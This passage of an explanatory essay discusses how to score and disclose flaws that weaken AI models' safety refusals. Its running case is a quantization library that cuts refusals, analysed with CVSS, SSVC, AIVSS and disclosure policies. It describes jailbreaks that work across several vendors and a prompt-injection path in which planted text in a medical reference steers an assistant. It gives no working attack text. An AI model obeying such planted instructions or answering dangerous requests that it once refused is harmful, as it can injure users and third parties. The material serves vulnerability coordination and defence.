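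Low attack complexity is supposed to mean that an attacker can expect repeatable success, but the compressed model still refuses 86% of the test requests. The other ratings (network access, no privileges, no help from anyone else) describe the normal conditions for using a public chatbot. Any behavioral flaw in such a chatbot would get the same 3.887 points, whether the model gave out weapons instructions or was slightly rude. Those points make up nearly three quarters of the 5.3 score.

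The vLLM cache collision described earlier shows how the same terms work with an attacker. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) lists a network attack with high complexity, low privileges, required user interaction and unchanged scope, and the only impact is a low one on integrity. The attacker has to construct a colliding prompt, needs basic access and depends on another user, so exploitability is only

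$$8.22\times0.85\times0.44\times0.62\times0.62\approx1.182$$

Adding 1.412 for low integrity impact gives 2.594, which rounds up to 2.6. If the quantizer flaw also has low integrity impact, the whole difference between 2.6 and 5.3 comes from exploitability. The quantizer flaw may well deserve the higher rank, since it reaches everyone who uses the model. But it ranks higher because an attack would be easy, not because so many people are already getting worse answers.

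CVSS 3.1 also has optional temporal metrics, which adjust the score as circumstances change. When an official fix appears, an analyst can multiply the score by 0.95, so 5.3 falls to 5.1 after rounding up. This makes sense for ordinary software, but less for a quantizer, because the files it has already compressed stay faulty after the fix.

The constants in the CVSS formula come from expert judgment about security bugs. FIRST explains that its CVSS group assigned each of a set of real vulnerabilities a severity level, then worked with the consulting firm Deloitte to adjust the formula until it reproduced those levels to within half a point. There is no reason to expect a formula fitted this way to rank behavioral flaws correctly.

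### How far raters agree

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS at work and had done so for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four vulnerabilities from short written descriptions. The researchers chose common vulnerabilities involving metrics that experts found troublesome, so the results may overstate how much CVSS users disagree in general.

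For a flaw in Google's Chrome browser, about 70% of participants chose a network attack vector and 30% a local one. For stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code on a web page and visitors' browsers run it, 58% thought the attack required user interaction. The researchers measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, and got 0.02 for that question. One participant said that asking ten people about scope gets you "10 coin tosses", and the coefficient for scope was between 0.04 and 0.08 for all five vulnerabilities.

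Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them each rescored two of their original vulnerabilities. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 fell into a different severity level, and 68% of these participants changed the level of at least one vulnerability.

More experience with CVSS did not make people more accurate. Participants who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it. Only 11 people had taken FIRST's course on version 3.1, so the study can't show much about formal training.

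The results most relevant to tooling flaws concern two weaknesses that an attacker cannot exploit directly, such as a server that reveals which software it runs. Between 7% and 9% of participants gave these a severity of "none", far more than for ordinary vulnerabilities, and some commented that they weren't vulnerabilities. One participant chose a physical attack vector just to bring the score down to "low". An analyst could easily treat the quantizer flaw the same way, deciding how serious it feels and then choosing answers to match.

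Wunder and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which had 384 participants and used version 2 of CVSS. In that survey, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the National Vulnerability Database. Still, 80% of the participants in Wunder and colleagues' study considered CVSS useful, often because it gives security teams and customers a common language.

### Fewer second opinions from NIST

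Until April 2026, users could check CNAs' scores against NIST's own. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zscaler, Inc. as of 10/11/2025* (2025) compares the security company's metric values with NIST's, and 164 of 224 matched (73.2%). For one flaw, Zscaler rated attack complexity high and the privileges required low, while NIST's analyst rated complexity low and found that no privileges were required. Those two differences alone make NIST's exploitability score 2.4 times Zscaler's.

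NIST analyzed nearly 42,000 CVE records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but could not keep up. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. NIST has stopped routinely giving records a second score, and it now adds details promptly only to records in its priority groups. SC Media, a security news site, lists three groups: vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software classified as critical. NIST still lists other records but gives them the lowest priority. It also moved its backlog of unanalyzed records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.

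A flaw with no attacker is unlikely to appear in a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. An AI library would therefore have to qualify through government use or by counting as critical software, and many small quantization projects probably won't. The CNA's score will usually be the only one, so if the CNA doesn't provide it, the record may have no score. Anyone can email NIST to request an analysis or a separate score, which it will provide as resources allow.

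Losing a second score is serious if the first is a guess. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, a 2026 study of how consistently the database and the CNAs score vulnerabilities, observes that users typically rely on whatever score is available without checking its status. With a flaw like the quantizer's, they could not know that another analyst might have chosen 7.5.

Vendors that distribute open-source software sometimes publish their own scores. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-25183* gives the vLLM flaw a score of 2.6, the same as OSV, and shows no score from NIST's database. Red Hat also warns that scores for open-source components can differ between vendors, because vendors may ship different versions and build the software differently.

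In August 2026, NIST asked for ideas on modernizing the National Vulnerability Database. In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

### Safety in CVSS 4.0

CVSS version 3.1 leaves threats to life and property out of the score. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) allows for them in two places. A supplier can mark a supplemental metric called Safety as "present" or "negligible", but supplemental metrics never change the score. When an organization that uses the product adjusts the score for its own systems, it can also set the impact on the integrity or availability of other systems to "Safety", a level above "high", if exploiting the flaw could injure someone.

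Both use definitions from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment:

| Category | Harm to people | Counts as a safety impact |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | Yes |
| Critical | One death | Yes |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | Yes |
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | No |

These categories suit a flaw that lets an attacker change the dose on a hospital's infusion pump. They can also cover some of the harm caused when a model stops refusing dangerous requests. For example, a person who follows a chatbot's recipe and breathes in poisonous gas may suffer a major injury. But the injury must also be a predictable result of someone exploiting the flaw, and analysts may disagree about whether it was, since the person chose to follow the recipe.

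Most behavioral harm does not injure anyone in this sense. Grok's antisemitic posts would not count, and neither would biased advice about loans or an answer that reveals someone's medical history. Suppliers may also leave the Safety metric blank, and FIRST says a blank does not mean there is no danger. FIRST intends the metric for systems with a safety-related purpose, and few developers would describe a general chat model that way.

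### Other methods, tried on the same flaw

CERT/CC's Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree to produce a decision instead of a number. In the version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the decision depends on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attack can be automated, how much control an attacker would gain, and how badly an attack could affect essential services and public well-being. The possible decisions, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

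No attacker is known to be exploiting the quantizer flaw, so the result would be Track unless the analyst rated the effect on the public as high. Analysts could reasonably rate that effect differently for a children's homework app and a company's internal coding assistant. This is an advantage over a CVSS base score, which is meant to be the same for everyone. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* also defines harm more broadly than CVSS does, including environmental damage and financial losses. But the tree has no question about how much a model's behavior has changed, and two of its four questions are about how attackers operate. The CVE Program recommends that the AI companies in its pilot provide SSVC analyses, but notes that CNAs do not commonly supply them.

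An organization that switches from CVSS to SSVC should expect its priorities to change order. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with SSVC and with two systems that rate the likelihood of exploitation. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Every comparison with CVSS fell between −0.01 and 0.01. Some disagreement is expected because the systems measure different things, but a user who sees only one of them may not realize how much the priorities depend on which system is used.

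OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for AI agents, which are models that can take actions. According to Spektion, a security vendor, the analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, then gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1 based on how much the agent's capabilities add to the danger. The final score also reflects current threats and any protections in place.

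For the quantizer, AIVSS would distinguish a simple chat window from an agent that can send email, which CVSS alone may not do. But it has no separate input for the ten-point drop in refusals, because its ten factors describe the agent and not the flaw. It also requires a CVSS score to start from, and Spektion says it depends on a published CVE. A flaw that a CNA has turned down would therefore have no starting score.

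Raters agreed well in one test of AIVSS. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, one person scored the threats and eight others then applied the same instructions. The eight answered only the individual questions, and the severity levels derived from their answers matched the original in 111 of 120 cases. This looks much better than the results of Wunder and colleagues, but the raters had practiced on two examples first, and two people can choose different answers and still reach the same level. The threats also all came from one system, so the test shows only that a small group can apply the method consistently after some practice.

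Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems sorts vulnerabilities by what an attacker does, such as manipulating a model's answers, tampering with its training or extracting information from it. Each type is rated from low to critical based partly on who is harmed, so the classification can distinguish tricking a chatbot in one's own conversation from planting instructions that affect someone else. The quantizer flaw doesn't match any of those attacks. An analyst could apply the classification only to an attack that the weaker refusals made possible, which again leaves out ordinary users who get a worse answer.

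Researchers who study jailbreaks have developed scales for the answers themselves. StrongREJECT, a benchmark from 2024, gives a refusal 0. For any other answer, a grader rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5, and the ratings become a score:

$$\frac{(\text{specific}-1)+(\text{convincing}-1)}{8}$$

This would add useful information to the reporter's count of 55 lost refusals, because the damage would be much smaller if the new answers were vague and averaged 0.2 than if they were detailed and averaged 0.9. The scale still gives the same score to equally good answers about picking a lock and growing a pathogen, and it does not account for how many people use the model.

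CVSS does not distinguish well between kinds of jailbreak. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, scored several kinds with CVSS 3.1 and found that most had the same severity. It assumed high impact on integrity and low impact on confidentiality and availability, because a successful attacker can make the model do as they wish and may see some sensitive data. With those impact values and the exploitability values used above, the quantizer scores 8.6, higher than any score in the earlier table. The review also used OWASP's older risk rating method, which produces a label instead of a number. That method usually gave higher severities and labeled six threats critical, while CVSS labeled none critical.

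### Scoring a whole attack path

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, argue that CVSS scores are similar partly because each attack on a model is scored in isolation. Their method scores the route an attacker takes through a whole system. They demonstrate it on a medical assistant that can read patient records and use outside tools, and consider attackers who want to interfere with treatment, steal records or make the system unavailable.

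The analyst draws a tree of the steps toward an attacker's goal and gives each step a CVSS exploitability value, taken where possible from a similar published CVE. If the attacker can choose between steps, the analyst uses the highest value, which belongs to the easiest step. If all the steps are necessary, the analyst uses the lowest value, which belongs to the hardest step. The analyst scores impact only once, at the goal, to avoid counting the same damage several times.

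Suppose a hospital compresses the model with version 2.4 of the library, and an attacker wants to influence treatment by planting instructions in a medical reference the assistant reads. Planting the text has an exploitability of 2.8. The attacker then needs the model to obey the text, which requires only a basic account. If the analyst treats the original model's resistance to such instructions as a protection that makes this step complex, its exploitability is 1.62, and the path takes the lower value. With high integrity impact at the goal, the path scores

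$$3.595+1.62=5.215\rightarrow5.3$$

If the quantizer removed that resistance completely, the second step would rise to 2.84. Planting the text would then be the harder step, and the path would score

$$3.595+2.8=6.395\rightarrow6.4$$

This is a sensible way to show how a weaker model makes a particular system more dangerous. It also shows where the hospital can intervene, for instance by controlling who can edit the reference. Nagaraja and Bahsi rank these protections by cost on a scale from 1 to 4, so a hospital can compare a cheap change to its settings with an expensive redesign.

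Attack complexity has only two values, so a model that resists attacks somewhat less often than before will score either 5.3 or 6.4, depending on which value the analyst chooses. Monitoring and logging do not change the score, although they may limit the damage. If a doctor asks an honest question and the compressed model gives a dangerous answer, there is no attack path to score.

### What a score for alignment flaws would need

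None of these methods covers everything a maintainer would want to know about lost refusals. A score designed for the purpose would have to capture at least five things:

- **Size of the change.** The score should use the reporter's whole interval for the drop in refusals as well as the ten-point estimate, because a small test may leave much more uncertainty.
- **Danger of the subject.** Losing 50 refusals about pirated films is less serious than losing five about nerve agents. The reporter can sort the 55 lost refusals by subject, though some groups will be too small for a reliable rate.
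- **Number of deployments.** FIRST explicitly leaves the number of affected customers out of CVSS. For a flaw that affects everyone in the course of ordinary use, that number helps determine how much harm occurs.
- **The model's permissions.** A chatbot can only give bad advice, while an agent with access to a bank account can act on it.
- **Ease of notice.** CVSS analysts assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw. For an alignment flaw, it matters more whether users can tell, because a fault that nobody notices may continue for months.

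The main objection to combining these into one number is that the weights are moral choices. Suppose an analyst rates two flaws from 0 to 10 on each point, with invented ratings:

| | Quantizer flaw | Template fault |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | 3 | 8 |
| Danger of the subject | 9 | 3 |
| Number of deployments | 4 | 8 |
| Permissions | 1 | 4 |
| Difficulty of noticing | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.0 |
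| Average with danger counted twice | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Average with deployments counted twice | 4.8 | 5.5 |

An analyst who worries most about rare disasters would fix the quantizer first, while one who worries most about the number of people affected would start with the template. Both calculations are correct. If the library published only the final score, its users could not tell which priority they had adopted.

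Averaging also assumes that the ratings are evenly spaced, so that going from 3 to 4 adds as much danger as going from 8 to 9. Nobody has shown that this is true. OWASP's description of AIVSS, which adds together ten factors that are also rankings, includes a statistical caveat about this.

CVSS has the same weakness, and people still find it useful. Its weights are at least public, whereas without a published score a security team would probably rank its open bugs by habit or by who complained loudest. One participant surveyed by Wunder and colleagues liked the questions in CVSS but disliked the scoring, which seems about right for alignment flaws too. The five answers would be worth publishing even if nobody agreed on how to combine them.

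The rules for CVSS 3.1 already let outside groups add metrics for fields such as safety and privacy, provided that they don't change the existing formulas and list the new values separately. If an extension has its own score, it must adjust the CVSS score, so a score for alignment flaws would inherit the 3.887 points for an attacker who may not exist. But a score is optional, so a library could publish the standard CVSS vector for security teams and, on a second line, the five answers for people who run the model.

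## Deciding whom to tell and how long to wait

The reporter has good evidence that version 2.4 of the quantization library weakens refusals, and people are still compressing models with it every day. The reporter could warn them immediately, or report the problem privately to the maintainers first under an embargo.

### The case for and against an embargo

The Ollama memory error described earlier shows why secrecy can help. If the finder had published before a patch existed, attackers could have begun reading passwords from exposed servers the same day, and most owners' only defense would have been to take their servers offline. The PHP Foundation, in *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), calls a private report "a head start" for this reason. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says disclosure practices have in many cases shortened the time between discovery and repair.

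An embargo also needs a deadline, because a maintainer who expects the flaw to stay secret indefinitely has little reason to hurry. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure led companies to release patches much faster.

The main argument against an embargo is that users cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. If attackers find the flaw independently, secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. The wait may also be due to a backlog of reports rather than the difficulty of the fix. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who use language models to find bugs. A report about lost refusals may sit in the same queue for weeks.

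The argument for secrecy is weaker for the quantizer because it can harm ordinary users even without an attacker. People also don't need to wait for a fix, since anyone who compresses models can restore the old block size today.

Private notice is useful even when there is no attacker, because the maintainers can check the report before thousands of people act on it. A mistaken warning could lead users to switch to another quantizer that damages the model's refusals more. But the check takes days, while the embargoes common in software security last weeks or months.

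### Publish or wait: an illustration

Suppose a flaw causes harm $H$ each day, and a warning would avert a share $s$ of it. Publication would also add harm $M$ each day, from people who learn of the flaw and misuse it. A simple rule is to publish at once if

$$sH > M$$

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The ordinary bug is an unpatched memory error in a server program. A few attackers already know about it and break into two servers a day. If the finder published, 10% of owners would disconnect their servers, but new attackers would break into 40 others every day.

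For the quantizer, suppose that people who mean no harm send the affected copies 3,000 dangerous requests a day. The ten-point drop in refusals produces 300 extra answers, and one in 100 of those leads to an injury. A warning would avert a third of these injuries. It would also lead 50 people a day who want to hurt someone to try an affected copy. The copy would answer five more of them than the original model would, and one in 20 of those extra answers would lead to an injury.

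| | Server bug | Quantizer flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per day now | 2 break-ins | 3 injuries |
| Share that a warning would avert | 10% | One third |
| Harm averted per day | 0.2 break-ins | 1 injury |
| Harm added per day by publication | 40 break-ins | 0.25 injuries |
| Result | Wait | Publish |

Both results depend on the inputs. If attackers were already breaking into 500 servers a day, a warning would prevent 50 break-ins and the finder should publish. If each misuse of the quantizer's copies injured ten people instead of one, publication would add 2.5 injuries a day and the reporter should wait.

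The hardest number to estimate for the server bug is how many attackers have already found it, since a careful intruder leaves few traces. Security teams can at least work from server logs and records of past attacks. The reporter of the quantizer flaw has much less to work from, because many people run compressed models on their own machines, where nobody else sees the requests, and no one has a reliable figure for how often a dangerous answer leads to an injury.

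The severity of the worst misuse is even harder to estimate and can determine the result, so the reporter should sort the 55 lost refusals by subject before choosing a date. If most are about household chemicals, early publication looks right. If several are about biological weapons, even a small chance of helping one capable person could outweigh many ordinary injuries.

The rule applies to one day at a time, but an embargo is only worthwhile if fewer people are exposed when it ends than when it began. A server bug usually meets this condition, because owners can install the patch on the day they hear about it. The quantizer flaw may not, because copies that people have already downloaded stay faulty after the fix. Publishing after 60 days might enable nearly as much misuse as publishing on the first day, and ordinary users would have gone those 60 days without a warning.

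The reporter can also publish only part of the finding. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from a Canadian government department, recommends explaining the methods and results of an evaluation while withholding details that could enable misuse. For the quantizer, the public warning could name version 2.4, give the size of the drop and explain how to restore the old setting. The reporter could keep the 500 requests and the model's answers private. This would reduce $M$, though not to zero, because a malicious reader would still learn which copies to try. It would leave $s$ almost unchanged, since users don't need to see a dangerous answer to change a setting.

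### Five groups to tell

CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is no one. For the quantizer flaw, there are at least five groups to tell.

The library's maintainers can restore the old default, so they come first. The model's developer can repeat the test and warn its own users. Hosting platforms can label the affected files and contact the uploaders, who have to remake them. Finally, deployers, the businesses and individuals who run the copies, have to replace them. A business may also have legal deadlines for reporting any serious harm.

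Each new recipient may leak the news, whether through carelessness or by making a visible change to a public file. If every recipient has the same independent chance $p$ of leaking it during the embargo, the chance that $n$ recipients all keep it private is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%, and the groups have the invented sizes below.

| Group added | Recipients added | Total told | Chance of no leak |
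|---|---|---|---|
| Library maintainers | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| Model developer | 1 | 2 | 96% |
| Hosting platforms | 3 | 5 | 90% |
| Uploaders | 40 | 45 | 40% |
| Deployers | 200 | 245 | Under 1% |

The reporter can reasonably expect the first three groups to keep a secret for a few weeks, though a company with a thousand employees may leak more easily than a project with two volunteers. Telling every uploader and deployer is close to publishing, so the reporter might as well have a public warning ready by that point.

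Giving people less detail helps only a little. Even a bare request to remake files with blocks of 32 weights would tell an uploader roughly what was wrong. The maintainers may also reveal the flaw by changing the default block size in a public code repository, where anyone can see the change.

One compromise is to ask the hosting platforms which affected files people download most, and contact only the uploaders of those files. Ten uploaders might account for most downloads. With 15 recipients in all, the chance of no leak would be about 74%, and users would have safe replacements on the day of the announcement.

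Telling only a few people also has drawbacks. Anthropic at first restricted how companies in Glasswing, its program for finding software bugs with the model Mythos, could share what they found. Lawmakers in Washington worried that the restrictions could hold back wider defensive work. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that the company relaxed its rules amid political and industry scrutiny. Participants may now share their findings with other companies' security teams, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public.

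The order of contact can also matter for contractual reasons. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each organization separately, but in its bounty terms it asks finders not to reveal a vulnerability to a third party before receiving written confirmation. A reporter who submitted the quantizer flaw to a model developer under similar terms might have to delay telling the library's maintainers. It is safer to contact the maintainers first, or to ask the developer in advance whether the terms allow telling them.

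### What published policies would recommend

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, is the closest match to the reporter's problem because it covers both attacks and bad behavior. It governs how Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, handles the flaws it finds. For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, though it may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

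For behavioral flaws, such as flattery or deception, Transluce decides case by case whether to publish and whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible, whether the provider is likely to make it during the private period, and whether secrecy then would help or harm the public. The last consideration is close to the rule in the illustration. Transluce would lean toward publishing if the news helped people choose safer products without much helping malicious actors.

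The quantizer flaw could be either a security vulnerability or a behavioral flaw. Transluce counts a small number of severe safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work across many subjects and could help with weapons. To count, a weakness must have a specific fix and give malicious actors meaningful help. The quantizer flaw has a specific fix, but a model that still refuses 86% of dangerous requests probably gives them little help. The flaw therefore looks behavioral unless the lost refusals are concentrated in a subject like biological weapons.

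The flaw is behavioral, and the maintainers could fix it simply and quickly. Both facts favor giving them notice, while the effect on the public favors a short wait. Transluce may also withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, especially for open-weight models and other systems that can't feasibly be repaired. Under this policy, the reporter could reasonably give the maintainers short private notice and then publish a warning that omits the dangerous requests.

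Anthropic's terms are stricter about time but cover a different problem. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to security bugs that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not to the behavior of models, including Claude. Anthropic's November announcement, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), cut the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for critical and high-severity bugs and 45 days for others. The change applies to bugs reported from January 1, 2027. The deadline remains seven days for bugs that attackers are already exploiting.

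The company gave two reasons for the change. AI can now help maintainers write fixes, and a bug that one model finds is increasingly likely to turn up when someone else uses another. If there is a constant chance $r$ each day that someone else discovers the bug, the chance that it is still private after $t$ days is

$$(1-r)^t$$

If the chance of someone rediscovering the bug were 0.5% a day, an invented rate, the bug would have an 86% chance of staying private for 30 days and a 64% chance for 90. At 2% a day, also invented, the chances would fall to 55% and 16%. Anthropic reported that rediscovery is becoming more common but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot tell which rate is closer to the real one.

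*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security company Calif found one with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both.

Shorter deadlines will probably mean that Anthropic publishes more bugs before anyone has fixed them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. This figure understates how well maintainers respond, since some reports were recent and others may have been mistaken. But it suggests that finding bugs has become much faster than fixing them. Because of this, Anthropic gives maintainers who are making progress a 14-day extension, and allows more time for unusually difficult repairs. After a patch appears, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before publishing full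 technical details.

Anyone could rediscover the quantizer flaw without AI by sending the same requests to both models. A malicious user would only need to notice that one copy answers more readily, without understanding the cause. This is another reason to keep the wait short.

OpenAI's plan, which Zorz describes, has no fixed deadline. It grew out of a two-month effort to fix the PHP flaws and is for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. There are five stages:

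1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the bug and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Selected organizations get early notice so that they can prepare their own protections.
3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

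OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how many people they can protect, how long they need to prepare and whether they can keep a secret. The maintainers would make the final decision. Uploaders of popular compressed models can protect thousands of users with one new file, but a platform may know little more about them than a username. The group would reconsider its timing if the flaw leaked, if attackers began using it, or if a public patch revealed it. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the private period should last and how to weigh wide early notice against the risk of leaks.

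This plan fits the quantizer poorly because the public hears about the problem last. Telling the public last makes sense when users can do nothing until the patch arrives, but here they could change a setting on the first day.

HiddenLayer's *Responsible disclosure policy* has a useful rule for maintainers who don't reply. If a vendor has not acknowledged a report within 15 days, HiddenLayer considers it unresponsive and publishes the details after 45 days. If maintainers reply but are unlikely to have a fix in the agreed time, HiddenLayer requires them to post an advisory with possible protections.

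| Policy | Covers | Time before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | Exploitable flaws in AI systems | Generally up to 60 days |
| Transluce, behavioral flaws | Most problems with a model's behavior | Decided case by case |
| Anthropic, from January 2027 | Security bugs it finds in others' software | 30 or 45 days, or 7 if attackers are using the bug |
| OpenAI's staged plan | Critical flaws in widely used software | No fixed period |
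| HiddenLayer | Software from vendors who do not respond | 45 days |

### Evaluators with access from the developer

An evaluator who works with a developer's permission may see a flaw before the public can use the model, but may have less freedom to publish it. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, addresses this in its AEF-1 standard. According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

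SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has explained how it applies the terms. It shows its report to the developer before publication. The developer can ask it to redact confidential business information but cannot remove results for being unfavorable. SecureBio also withholds dangerous biological details, which it identifies by checking a standard called BioTIER, consulting representatives of academia, civil society and governments, or both. It tells readers if any redaction materially affects the conclusions.

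These terms would protect a finding that a developer's own compressed model refused less often, but perhaps not every detail of the cause. If the developer used a private quantizer, it could argue that the block size was confidential. The public would then learn that refusals had fallen, but maintainers of other quantizers might not learn enough to check for the same mistake.

A contract can also override an evaluator's usual policy. Transluce accepts that evaluators with privileged access, which would include anyone embedded at a company, may have to sign nondisclosure agreements that prevent Transluce from following its own rules. It promises to then follow the spirit of the policy as far as the agreement allows. An evaluator who expects to find tooling flaws should therefore negotiate the right to warn outside maintainers before starting work.

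### CERT/CC and flaws with several owners

A coordinator can find the right recipients and agree with them on a disclosure date. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988. Its parent institute at Carnegie Mellon University also runs an AI Security Incident Response Team. The team grew out of an urgent need that the institute's researchers saw in the summer of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*.

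CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* reports that many problems the center first identified in a 2014–2015 study of internet-connected devices also apply to AI systems. One lesson from the center's AI work is that finders often tell too few people. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team, explains that a finder may discover a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors have the same weakness.

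In 2025, CERT/CC handled a case in which two jailbreaks worked on several companies' models. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows when it notified each company before publishing on April 25:

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
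| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X | April 8 | 17 | None |

CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low severity individually but considered them more dangerous because they affected so many services. It reported that various vendors had changed their services in response but listed the status of six of the seven companies as unknown, so readers could not tell which of them had fixed the problem.

DeepSeek, the only company with a statement in the note, called the first jailbreak a traditional attack on a model's safety restrictions, not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The vendor list therefore marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" for that jailbreak, even though CERT/CC's description includes it among the affected services. CERT/CC can only publish both positions, but the independent adjudication panel that Cattell and colleagues propose could settle such disputes over classification.

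CERT/CC also handles flaws in model tooling. Three weeks before the jailbreak note, it published a note on flaws in how PyTorch Lightning, a training library, loaded saved data. That was a conventional security problem with one main project to contact. The quantizer flaw involves both a library and a model's behavior, and most of the people who need to act are uploaders and users. CERT/CC could contact the library's maintainers and the large platforms, but it would probably rely on the platforms to reach everyone else.

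Even companies can be hard to reach. Piao, Li and Woods, in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no established channel for reports.

### A coordination center for AI flaws

The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel propose would do this work specifically for AI. It would send each report to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, it would set the length of the delay and handle requests for more time. The center could then weigh the interests of all these groups, instead of leaving the decision to the first company that receives a report.

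Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) make a similar case for jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They want an independent clearinghouse to notify all affected developers and relevant government agencies at the same time, under a limited embargo. They argue that the nondisclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programs currently leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models may tell the second company about it.

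Google instead argues that problems with model content require long-term work across several disciplines, and it prefers that people report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Google's argument is stronger for flaws in a model's training than for the quantizer flaw, which someone can fix just by restoring a setting.

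FLARE-AI, an open-source website released in July 2026, implements part of the proposed system. It turns a finder's answers into a standard report and can send it to several organizations. Longpre and colleagues developed it after comparing 12 existing reporting systems. Eight coordinated with other organizations in some way, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google's bug program asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or planned to do so soon. Recipients consider this information critical in deciding what to handle first.

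Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organizations separately could take a finder a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, could replace those separate reports with one form, though at launch it delivered reports to only a few organizations. One planned route would send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff would review them and, if they thought disclosure was warranted, arrange it with the affected vendors.

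The most serious objection to a central body is the risk of leaks. Its database would be an attractive target because it would hold reports of unfixed flaws from many companies. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally and letting the finder choose who receives them. But if the finder sends a report to a dozen organizations, any of them could leak it. At the 2% rate used earlier, the chance that all of them keep it private is 78%. Without a central holder, there is also no one responsible for agreeing on a publication date unless CERT/CC or another coordinator takes the case.

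Trust is also a problem, since someone must decide what counts as a flaw and how long companies may keep it private. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that defining a flaw involves judgments about acceptable behavior that others may dispute. Finders would stop trusting a center that granted every request for more time, and developers would stop cooperating if it published too readily. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the participating AI companies pay for rewards to finders. If those companies also paid the center's staff, people might doubt its independence.

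Taking part in coordinated disclosure can also be harder for small developers. Longpre and colleagues warn that large organizations can more easily connect their systems to machine-readable reports. This matters for model tooling because a widely used quantizer may have only a few volunteer maintainers. A center that expected them to join meetings and answer requests by a deadline might slow the repair. One clear email with a test they can run would probably help them more.

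FLARE-AI is not yet designed for flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, a problem Longpre and colleagues leave for future work. Its automatic routing starts from the affected model, so a report on the quantizer flaw might go to the chat model's developer and not to the maintainers of the library that caused the problem. The reporter can still download the finished report and send it to the maintainers directly.

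## Submitting to a bug bounty program

The reporter has spent a week testing the quantizer and may hope to be paid. Several AI companies run bug bounties, but each pays only for certain kinds of findings. Some also restrict what reporters may tell other people, so the reporter should read the terms before submitting.

### What AI companies pay for

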